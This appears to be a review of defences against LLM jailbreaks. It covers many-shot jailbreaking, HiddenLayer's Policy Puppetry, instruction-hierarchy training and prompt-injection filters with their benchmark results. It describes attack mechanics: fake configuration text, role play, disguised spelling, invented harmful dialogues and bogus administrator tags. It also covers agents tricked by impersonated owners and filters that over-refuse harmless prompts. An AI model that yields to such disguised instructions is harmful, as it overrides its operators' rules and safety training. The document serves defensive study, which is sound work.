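Operators who rent a model through an API usually can't retrain it freely, but they can add text to the prompt. Anthropic tested two additions on Claude 2.0. One was a set of examples of the assistant refusing harmful questions, placed before the user's text. The other was a warning against jailbreaks, placed both before and after the user's text. At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the example refusals and 2% with the warnings. Results for shorter attacks followed the same pattern.

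The paper's main text attributes these figures to deceptive content, but its appendix describes 256 test questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because 205 shots without a defence had produced harmful replies to 73% of deceptive requests but an average of 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%.

The in-context-learning account would predict roughly this weak an effect from the example refusals. Anthropic recorded refusals to 20 additional questions for this defence. If each appeared once in the prompt and cancelled one harmful example, the attacker would still have the equivalent of 185 shots. An operator could add more refusals, but would have to pay for a longer prompt with every user message, and the attacker could also add more examples.

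The warnings are instructions, so there don't need to be as many of them as there are examples in the attack. The second warning also comes after the invented dialogue, close to where the model starts its reply. Either feature could explain the large effect, but Anthropic tested the two warnings only as a pair, so the contribution of each warning is unknown.

The fall from 61% to 2% is the largest improvement in Anthropic's paper, and it required no training. But the researchers did not measure whether the method made the model less useful, and they recommend that later work do so. With a jailbreak warning around every prompt, a model may treat a nurse's question about overdoses or a long list of labelled abuse reports as suspicious. It might also follow harmless examples less closely. Ackerman and Panickssery did check their fine-tuned model for unnecessary refusals.

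### Whether warnings hold up in long prompts

Two papers from 2026 found that protective instructions can lose their effect as the text around them grows. Neither tested many-shot jailbreaking.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) studied indirect prompt injection by giving models a question and a document that contained a planted instruction, then counting how often they obeyed the instruction. Each of 694 questions came with a short passage and with a version expanded to about 4,000 words, so differences between questions cannot explain the results. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over five styles of attack.

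| Protective text | Short passage | About 4,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the document | 43% | 81% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51% | 80% |
| User's question repeated after the document | 29% | 25% |

The reminder and the warning prevented many attacks in short passages, but in long ones the model followed the planted instruction slightly more often with them than without. Phan and colleagues conclude that longer text dilutes the reminder and the warning. The two other models showed no comparable rise. On Llama 3.2 3B, the reminder and the warning had almost no effect even in short passages, so longer text had little benefit to reduce. On Qwen3 30B, the warning helped modestly at both lengths.

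Repeating the user's question after the document worked well as a defense, which suggests that position in the prompt matters. It was less effective against a stronger attack that Phan and colleagues designed to get past their own filter. That attack's success rate rose from 16% in short passages to 40% in long ones.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested much longer prompts. They put a safety instruction in the system prompt of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and a known jailbreak at the end, with up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about the history of horses in between. With no padding, the instruction raised the share of failed jailbreaks by about 20 percentage points. The benefit shrank as they added text, and eventually the model resisted fewer jailbreaks with the instruction than without it for the same padding.

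Lowet and Kurzeja propose that the model pays less attention to the system prompt when more text separates it from the attack. To test this, they compared the protective instruction with defences that change the model's computation at every token, which remained effective at all lengths. The result fits their explanation, but the padding test used only one family of jailbreaks. Both papers also promote their own alternatives to protective instructions, so independent tests would be useful.

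These findings apply most directly to the first of Anthropic's two warnings, because the invented dialogue in a many-shot attack separates it from the final question, just as the horse book separated the system prompt from the jailbreak. The second warning stays next to the final question however many examples the attacker adds. Its closest equivalent in Phan and colleagues' tests was the repeated question, whose effect did not weaken with length against the ordinary attacks. But the warning may not behave the same way, because it is meant to make the model distrust the text rather than to remind it of its task.

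Anthropic's pair of warnings still held attack success to 2% with many-shot prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, slightly more than the longest padding in Lowet and Kurzeja's test. The harmful examples in those prompts also counteracted the warnings, whereas the horse book was harmless. The 2026 papers therefore give good reason not to rely on a single warning at the top of the system prompt, but weaker reason to doubt warnings at both ends.

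But the 2% figure comes from one model released in 2023 and attacks that the researchers had not adapted to the warnings. An operator considering this defence should test it on the current model, at the longest prompt the service accepts, with attackers who know about the warnings. The test should also include long harmless prompts, to find out how many the model starts to refuse.

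## How text disguised as configuration changes a model's behaviour

Policy Puppetry needs far less text than many-shot jailbreaking, whose longest prompts in Anthropic's tests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, the HiddenLayer post that introduced the technique, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report that they cut the prompt to about 200 tokens and it still worked on many models. A prompt that short cannot owe its effect to length or hundreds of examples. HiddenLayer attributes the effect to the model mistaking the user's text for policy it has to follow.

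### The parts of the prompt

The version HiddenLayer calls universal combines role play with text that reads like a policy. Some versions also disguise the harmful request by altering its spelling. The table lists what McCauley and colleagues claim each part does.

| Part | Claimed contribution |
|---|---|
| Text that reads as policy or configuration | Overrides the system prompt and the model's safety training |
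| Rules about the form of the reply | Make the attack stronger |
| Role play | Helps a single prompt work on nearly all models |
| Disguised spelling | Makes results more consistent for the most extreme requests and on more advanced models |

The exact file format seems to matter little. McCauley and colleagues say that the text can be in any format, as long as the model can interpret it as policy. Their explanation is hard to test, because any failed prompt can be put down to the model not interpreting it as policy. A proper test needs a way to check how the model interpreted the text without relying on whether the attack worked.

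One demonstration in the post comes close to testing policy text by itself. The researchers built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed refusal. They then sent it policy-like text written to defeat that particular system prompt. The text set rules for the reply but used no fictional scene or disguised spelling, and the chatbot wrote a treatment plan. Safety training does not generally teach models to withhold treatment plans, so the text had to override only the developer's instruction. This was therefore a direct prompt injection, and it does not show that policy text alone can get weapons instructions out of a model.

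### Rules and data in one stream

Pasting a copy of an ordinary program's settings file into a comment box doesn't change the program's settings, because the program treats comments as data. A language model, however, receives rules and data in the same stream, and the text alone doesn't prove who wrote it.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give the system tag more weight even without special training, because the assistant in their training conversations nearly always does what the system prompt asks. System prompts also tend to look alike, with headings, lists of rules and statements of what the assistant may do, so a model could learn to respond to those features as well as to the tag.

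Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence that models do something like this. They built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates which role the model assigns to each token. To train it, they repeated each passage of ordinary web text in five different role tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

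They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning, and found that the style of the reasoning affected the result more than its tags did. With the correct tags, the probe put the average probability that this text was reasoning at 85%. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user tags. In that last case, the probability that the text came from the user was only 2%.

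In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if mistaken roles helped the attacks. The same method could test whether a model represents HiddenLayer's prompts as system text. A positive result would support HiddenLayer's explanation much better than successful attacks do.

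*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compares the effects of tags and written claims of authority. The researchers gave 14 open models conflicting instructions on harmless matters, such as which tool to use first or where to save a file. They labelled one instruction as the operator's policy and put it, with identical wording, in either the real system message (the developer message on some models) or a user message. When this instruction came before the conflicting one, every model followed it less often in the system message than in the user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, with reasoning on or off.

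So the genuine tag gave the policy no advantage over a copy that anyone could have typed. These models may be more responsive to user messages, so the experiment does not show that the label had much effect.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already found that separating system and user prompts did not make six models reliably prioritise system instructions, even in simple formatting conflicts. According to Laddha and colleagues, the study also found that attributing a request to a chief executive in the plain text of a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

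Policy Puppetry might also work because the model fails to recognise the harmful request as one it should refuse. Safety training teaches a model to refuse the kinds of request it has seen, and a request inside a structured file with a fictional scene looks unlike most of them. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures what the user wants. Under this explanation, the attack works without the model mistaking the user for the developer.

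### The instruction hierarchy

Developers can train models to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI's original proposal for this, compares a language model to an operating system, which reserves full control of the machine for trusted code and gives other programs limited rights. Language models at the time in effect gave every instruction full rights, whoever wrote it.

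OpenAI's current version has four levels. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank OpenAI's own system message first, then the developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools. They define the hierarchy as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable replies one level at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

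B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Each level can narrow the choice further, but the model ignores an instruction that would leave no acceptable reply.

Suppose the developer of the finance chatbot restricts it to concise answers about finance. If a user asks for a table, the chatbot should comply, because a concise finance answer can be a table. If the user asks for a love poem, the chatbot should ignore the request, because no reply can satisfy both the developer and the user. Rewriting the request as a settings file should make no difference, because the procedure depends only on who sent an instruction and what they asked for.

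Guo and colleagues teach this ranking through reinforcement learning. Each training task pairs a high-priority instruction, such as an order to keep a PIN secret, with a conflicting message from someone with less authority. A second model, without safety guardrails, writes the conflicting message. It gets a limited number of tries against the model in training, revising its message after each failure. A short program then checks whether the final reply obeyed the high-priority instruction. As the trained model improves, the attacking model has to find better messages.

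A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing everything. To prevent this, some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has declared public. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2024 version had only three levels and used language models to grade the replies, which is more error-prone than grading them with a program.

The new training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one in eight still succeeded. The model became slightly less appealing in ordinary use, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical chat questions falling from 71% to 66%.

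Guo and colleagues kept several attacks out of training, including one that inserted a fake system message into lower-priority text. This was the closest attack in their tests to Policy Puppetry, and the trained model resisted it more often than the original model did. But the tasks involved things like secret PINs and required words. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a simple program cannot reliably grade them.

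### Whether Policy Puppetry is a failure of the hierarchy

HiddenLayer presents Policy Puppetry as the first universal technique to work "post-instruction hierarchy", meaning after developers had begun training models to rank instructions. A user's message should rank below the system prompt however the user formats it, so if formatting lets the user override the system prompt, the model has not learned the ranking.

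The healthcare chatbot fits this description well, since the developer's rule and the user's text conflicted and the model followed the user. The harmful content fits less clearly, because the hierarchy only ranks instructions in the prompt. If no system or developer message forbids help with weapons, the user's request conflicts with nothing above it, and the procedure would let it through. The safety training stored in the model's weights should stop the request. A jailbreak that succeeds under those conditions shows a weakness in safety training, even if the attacker's text looks like configuration.

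Developers can turn the second case into the first by writing a safety policy into the system prompt. When Guo and colleagues did this, their hierarchy training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. HiddenLayer's list of affected models omits the system prompts used, so it is unclear how many of the jailbreaks also broke the hierarchy. The list also omits which models had received hierarchy training, and jailbreaking a model without that training is not evidence that the training fails.

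Attacks had also defeated the instruction hierarchy before. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reported in 2024 that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the hierarchy did little to stop common prompt injections on that model. Rehberger advised against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools. HiddenLayer's claim to be first therefore rests on its technique working across nearly all major models.

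### The list of 21 models

In the post, McCauley and colleagues list 21 models and mark the technique as effective on all of them, though OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview needed what they call minor adjustments. All three reason before they answer, and the post describes the more advanced reasoning models as slightly more resilient. But the prompt worked without adjustment on DeepSeek R1, which is also a reasoning model.

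The list gives no success rates. McCauley and colleagues do not report how many requests they tried on each model, how many times they tried each one, or how they decided that an answer was harmful. "Effective" could mean that a model complied almost every time or only once. They also do not report checking whether the answers were accurate, and a model writing fiction may produce instructions that only sound expert.

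The post prints its prompts in full, which makes its central claim more credible because other people could easily have exposed it if it were false. McCauley also told TechSpective (2025) that the team first found the prompt effective on GPT-4o and was surprised when it worked on practically all the other models. If so, the prompt mostly succeeded on models that nobody had tuned it for. That is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but it does not show which part of the prompt exploited it.

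### Separating the format from the role play

HiddenLayer did not publish tests of each part alone. To measure what the configuration format contributes, a tester could send the same harmful requests in four forms, repeat each many times, and have the same judge assess all the answers. The invented success rates below show three possible outcomes.

| Form of the request | The format does the work | Role play does the work | Each needs the other |
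|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Configuration format only | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| Role play only | 4% | 39% | 6% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The combined prompt succeeds 40% of the time in every column, so testing it alone cannot distinguish the three outcomes, which call for different defences. If the configuration format causes the success, developers should concentrate on teaching models to ignore formatting when they rank instructions. This hierarchy training would do little about the underlying weakness if role play is the cause, because the format then adds little to the attack.

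A fuller experiment would also vary the rules about the reply and the disguised spelling, which makes 16 combinations of four parts that can each be present or absent. The rules about the reply should be tested separately because they could reduce refusals even when the text doesn't look authoritative. Users often ask for a particular form of output, such as a table with no commentary, and a refusal does not fit that form.

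The tester would also need to try the same request in a structured format with no apparent authority, such as a product catalogue. If the catalogue worked as well as the configuration file, the likely cause would be the unfamiliar format. If only the configuration file worked, HiddenLayer's explanation would be much more plausible.

Laddha and colleagues offer a useful example for such a study because they kept the wording fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Their results also show why position has to stay constant. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. A tester who moved the request while changing its format could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of configuration.

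### Independent tests

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested HiddenLayer's published prompt as a baseline on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It succeeded about 1% to 11% of the time on most of the test sets and about 29% of the time on HarmBench. The technique can therefore work on models outside HiddenLayer's list, but much less often than the word "universal" suggests.

These results do not show that the original claims were wrong. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models several months after HiddenLayer published its prompt, so developers had time to train against it. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises who is speaking from one that has memorised familiar attacks, and argue that current defences mostly rely on memorisation. Either kind of model could produce a low success rate for a famous prompt. Testing new prompts of the same type would be more informative,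 as would repeating HiddenLayer's test on its original 21 models.

Fake configuration text also failed in an agent study from February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents e-mail accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model. One researcher sent an agent text formatted as configuration commands, claimed that the agent's safety filters were off, and asked how to hotwire a car. The agent refused and replied that a user's formatting does not change how it operates.

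The same researcher then combined structured tags that claimed administrator privileges with role play based on cartoon characters, an approach close to HiddenLayer's. The agent refused more than 14 variations. Its responses dismissed the tags as words in angle brackets with no connection to real privileges.

Shapira and colleagues warn that their tests were simple case studies and that a failed attempt does not mean an attack is impossible. Several of the researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Later, someone posing as the owner persuaded an agent to send a false accusation to all its e-mail contacts. The agents' resistance to fake configuration therefore did not mean that they could reliably tell who was giving them orders.

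Neither study reports how often Policy Puppetry works on the leading commercial models of 2026. The agent study suggests that at least one recent model can recognise crude versions, but this is weak evidence about how models would handle a skilled attacker's prompts.

### Developers' responses and recent hierarchy results

SecurityWeek's report on Policy Puppetry includes no reply from any of the developers whose models HiddenLayer listed. But developers have changed their safety training in ways that are relevant to the technique. OpenAI had trained its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, it moved towards "safe-completions", which aim for the most helpful answer that stays within policy. OpenAI presented this as a general improvement, but disguising a question should matter less if training focuses on whether the answer is safe.

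OpenAI's hierarchy training is the more direct remedy. OpenAI says the version of GPT-5-Mini with the improved scores was an internal model, but the company released the training data for others to use.

Results for commercial models were already fairly good in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were the best at avoiding conflicts between system and user messages, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 and further ahead of the other models.

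Results have varied much more in tests across a wider range of models. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts between instructions. In a typical case, the system prompt forbids a word and the user tries to get the model to say it. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over instructions in tool output 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, and two of them also wrote the Policy Puppetry post, so the firm's commercial interest applies here too. The benchmark measures how well models handle conflicting instructions in general, not how often Policy Puppetry succeeds.

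Some open models do not follow the hierarchy at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some the user, and for others it made no difference which of the two an instruction came from. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system prompt.

The paper also examined Llama 3.1 8B, which usually followed the user over the system prompt, and found that its activations predicted which it would follow. Adjusting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, which suggests that the model had some internal basis for choosing between the two. The experiment covered only four conflicts, none of which involved safety.

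A model is unlikely to warn operators when its instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions and searched the replies for phrases that mentioned the conflict or hedged between the two. They found such phrases in at most 3% of the replies in which a model had followed one of the instructions. If a model obeys false configuration, its reply will probably give no sign that it had other instructions.

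## The kinds of input filter and what each one reads

A model's response rarely mentions conflicting instructions in the prompt, so operators who want to know about attacks have to check prompts separately. An input filter scores how suspicious a text is and compares the score with a threshold. The operator can block any prompt that scores above the threshold, or let it through and log it. Filters differ in how they compute the score and in what they treat as suspicious.

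### Rules, embeddings and small classifiers

A pattern rule searches the prompt for particular strings. It can be a list of phrases or a regular expression, which is a short formula describing a set of strings, such as everything formatted like a phone number. The prompt either matches or it doesn't. Rules are fast, and the operator can see why one fired. But a rule that blocks a phrase from a famous jailbreak also blocks a student who asks what the phrase means. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that rules suit threats with a fixed signature, such as a command that wipes a disk. They are less useful when the danger depends on purpose, since the same command can fetch a password for debugging or for theft.

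A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt is according to a language model, using the average negative log-likelihood of its tokens. It was an early defense against attacks that add machine-generated gibberish to a request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, tested one on nine types of attack. The threshold was the highest score of any plain harmful request. The filter flagged 38% of the gibberish attacks and none of the other eight types. Many-shot and Policy Puppetry prompts consist mostly of readable text, so a perplexity filter would probably miss them too.

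An embedding classifier first converts the whole prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then computes a score between 0 and 1, often by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The x values are the numbers in the embedding. The weights w and the constant b come from training on known attacks and harmless prompts. Only this last step needs training, so an operator can update the filter in seconds. The disadvantage is that one list of numbers has to represent the entire prompt, however long it is.

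Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that reads the prompt's tokens and outputs the probability of an attack. Meta trained the whole network for this task, instead of adding a last step to a general-purpose embedding. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger version has only about 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter guard model. On a data-centre chip, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.

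Meta wanted the first Prompt Guard to detect a broad range of attempts to divert a model from its task. It flagged too many harmless prompts because it had no information about the application's purpose. Its labels could also mislead operators. *PromptShield* (2025) found that it labelled the message "hello!" an injection, and the filter's developers explained that the "jailbreak" label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as telling the model to drop its instructions, giving it a new role or imitating the format of internal prompts.

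Many other classifiers of this type are available for free, and their quality varies. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated fifteen prompt-injection detectors, most of them small classifiers. It excluded two others because they flagged every excerpt from a set of harmless software documentation. The fifteen read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, a small fraction of the length of the longest many-shot prompts.

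### Guard models and general models as judges

A guard model such as Llama Guard outputs its verdict as text, and adds the type of risk if the prompt is unsafe. An operator with access to the guard's probabilities can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), the original Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreaks, so the model may fail to recognise a dangerous request inside a jailbreak template. The model also had trouble with disguised text and languages other than English.

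Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. One of these, GuardReasoner, was the most effective defence in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It reduced the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 23.7% to 13.5% when used as an input filter. It also caused some of the longest delays and used the most memory.

An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to judge the prompt. The simplest instructions, which *PromptShield* includes, define prompt injection and tell the model to answer 1 if it finds an attempt and 0 if not. OpenAI Guardrails, a set of filters that developers can add to their applications, asks for a verdict with a confidence score. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) has the judge assess the user's intent, the level of detail and the possible harm, and review its own reasoning before giving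 a verdict. These instructions scored higher than OpenAI's with every model tested, on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gave a Llama model four versions of the instructions and tested each on about 10,000 harmless prompts and indirect injections. The version with the lowest recall caught 11% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless prompts, while the version with the highest recall caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. A published result for "a language model as judge" therefore applies only to the instructions used in that test. NIST's warning that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard applies especially to guard models and judges, which are language models themselves.

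### Detectors that read the protected model

Some detectors examine the prompt's effect on the protected model instead of the prompt itself. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, use the probabilities that the model assigns to the first few tokens of its reply. For a harmless prompt, the model usually has one or two likely ways to begin. They found that a successful jailbreak spread the probability over more tokens, perhaps because the attack pushes the model towards an answer while its safety training still favours a refusal.

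Their detector takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the reply's first five positions and calculates the negative logarithm of each token's probability. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of data points, then uses these 250 numbers to classify the prompt as an attack or harmless. If it finds an attack, the system withholds the reply. The detector adds very little computation because the protected model calculates these probabilities anyway.

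Candogan and colleagues trained and tested the detector on four types of jailbreak, none of them many-shot. A many-shot attack might raise the model's probabilities for its first words, since hundreds of examples show it how to begin its reply. The detector, which has learned to associate attacks with uncertainty, could then miss it.

Other detectors read the protected model's activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on datasets excluded from its training. Ye and colleagues' role probe works similarly, and might detect when a model represents a user's text as system text. A third group of detectors uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the prompt or the weights would affect the model's output. Only someone who runs the model can access its activations and gradients, so operators who rent one through an API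 cannot use these methods.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that raising the activation classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced its recall on jailbreaks from 71.2% to 59.5%.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But detectors with similar AUCs can differ greatly at the thresholds operators use, as Meta's own tests on English prompts show:

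| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.98 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% |

Two invented detectors show how this can happen. The first scores 1.3% of harmless prompts above every attack and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUC is 0.987, but a threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. The second scores 2% of attacks below every harmless prompt and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUC is 0.98, and it can catch 98% of attacks with no false positives. An operator should therefore ask for recall at a stated false-positive rate and be wary of a vendor that gives only the AUC.

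A threshold that suits one type of attack can also fail on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set thresholds on direct attacks and kept them fixed for other types. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an AUC of 0.909 on hidden instructions meant to hijack an assistant, but missed 80.5% of them. Its scores were bunched together and the fixed threshold fell in the wrong place, so a better threshold would have caught many more. Changing the threshold would not have made good detectors of Prompt Guard 2, which had an AUC of only 0.62 on the same attacks, or a classifier from the security firm Protect AI, whose AUC of 0.42 was worse than guessing.

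### Harmful content and manipulation

A filter can look for harmful content, such as a question about making explosives, or for manipulation, such as an attempt to change the model's rules. Llama Guard mainly does the former and Prompt Guard the latter. *When Benchmarks Lie* measured the difference by testing filters on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks flagged |
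|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% |
| Llama model as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Activation classifier, threshold 0.5 | 69.7% | 71.2% |

The filters were not compared at the same false-positive rate, so these figures cannot show which is best. But the gap between Llama Guard's two results is large enough to matter. A jailbreak may consist mostly of an invented scene or a set of rules, which gives a content filter little to detect.

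Filters that look for manipulation, by contrast, often flag harmless requests that are worded like jailbreaks. *BELLS-O* (2026) put harmless requests into the same kinds of wrapper that jailbreaks use. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of these prompts on average. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Whether these count as false positives depends on the operator's aim. A bank may want to know that a customer is trying to manipulate its chatbot even if the question is innocent, whereas a creative writing service would annoy many of its users by flagging such requests.

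### The signals in many-shot jailbreaking and Policy Puppetry

The two techniques give filters different things to detect. The table lists the signals we would expect from how each technique and filter works:

| Filter | Many-shot jailbreaking | Policy Puppetry |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Many question-and-answer pairs in one message | Wording or layout from published prompts |
| Embedding classifier | Similarity to known many-shot prompts | Similarity to known configuration-style prompts |
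| Small classifier for manipulation | An invented dialogue, if the training data included some | Attempts to set rules, role play, imitation of internal prompts |
| Guard model for harmful content | Harmful questions and answers throughout the prompt | The harmful request, if the guard recognises it |
| General model as judge | The invented dialogue and its harmful content | The attempt to set policy and the purpose of the request |
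| Detector that reads the protected model | A high probability of a compliant reply | Activations that resemble those for system text |

A content filter has less harmful text to detect in a Policy Puppetry prompt, which may contain only one harmful request, or none. The prompt that made HiddenLayer's healthcare chatbot write a treatment plan contained nothing for such a filter to flag.

Vendors' documentation mentions some of these signals. Microsoft's page for *Prompt Shields*, a filter in its Azure cloud service, lists four categories of user attack: attempts to change system rules, mock conversations, role play and encoding. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes the filter as a fine-tuned model, so it belongs with the trained classifiers.

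HiddenLayer's full version of Policy Puppetry fits several of these categories because it combines rules with role play and sometimes disguises the spelling of the request. Many-shot jailbreaking is closest to the mock conversation, which Microsoft defines as invented turns that instruct the model to disregard its rules. A many-shot prompt doesn't need that instruction, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the category covers many-shot attacks, though it may well do so in practice.

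Microsoft gives no recall or false-positive rate for any category in its documentation, but warns that the filter may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts. The filter also limits the length of the text. Microsoft trained and tested it on eight languages and says its quality may vary in others. Operators can set the filter to block attacks or only annotate them, and Microsoft suggests annotation for those who get too many false positives.

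### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng et al. (2024) compared several of these methods on the same attacks. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, doubted that any fixed defence could stop every jailbreak, so they asked how well a defence could adapt after its operator had seen a few examples of a new attack.

The tests used six types of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, requests hidden inside other tasks, conversations that become harmful gradually and encoded requests. Each type had a standard version and a variant, to imitate attackers who change their methods. The many-shot variant used more shots. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 2 as the input filter. The harmful requests differed from those in the examples that the defences learned from.

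For each type of attack, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed examples. Peng and colleagues then used these examples and imitations to update the defence in five ways:

| Method | How it uses the examples |
|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes rules that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts |
| Embedding classifier | A logistic regression learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts |
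| Examples for the guard | The guard sees the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt before it gives a verdict |
| Fine-tuning the guard | Further training adjusts Llama Guard 2 on attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts |
| Defensive text | A language model writes a reminder that the system adds to similar prompts |

The defensive text is a way of rewriting the prompt, and the other four methods are filters. After fine-tuning the guard, the researchers reset its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many training prompts as before. Otherwise, the guard could have stopped more attacks just by blocking more prompts overall.

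Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each type, it cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind, and more than 15-fold on the variants. Regular expressions also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the standard attacks. They did much worse on the variants, as we would expect from rules that match particular strings, and so did the embedding classifier. The fine-tuned guard seems to have learned something more general about each type of attack.

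This result depended on the imitations. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across the standard versions and variants. With 1,000 imitations of each type, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The imitations helped regular expressions and the embedding classifier less, cutting attack success by roughly half.

Fine-tuning only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the low refusal rate, so a service with different users might see more false positives.

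The unmodified many-shot attack had a success rate of zero against the guard before any update. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the harmful content in the prompt, which an input classifier can easily detect. A version adapted to the guard did get through, and the study's other many-shot results are for that version. The adapted attack never succeeded on GPT-4o, so those results come only from the Llama and Mistral models.

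The zero is good evidence that a content filter can stop a plain many-shot attack, including one the guard has not seen before, but it does not show that the filter would stop an attacker who knows which guard the operator uses. The guard also read at most 8,192 tokens and cut out the middle of longer prompts. This did little harm here, presumably because the beginning and end of a plain many-shot prompt are also full of harmful exchanges.

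Rapid updating also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify harmful answers later, even if checking each one before the user sees it would be too slow. They warn that this may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

### Comparisons of newer filters

Several later studies have compared a wider range of filters, though mostly without updating them between attacks. The table shows the recall Wang and colleagues measured for four of these filters, placed in front of Llama 3 8B. Their nine attack types did not include many-shot jailbreaking or Policy Puppetry.

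| Filter | Handwritten jailbreaks | Jailbreaks refined by a language model | Disguised requests | Average of nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44% | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 100% | 6% | 6% | 40% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 93% | 64% | 72% |
| Gradient Cuff, which reads gradients | 94% | 91% | 87% | 73% |

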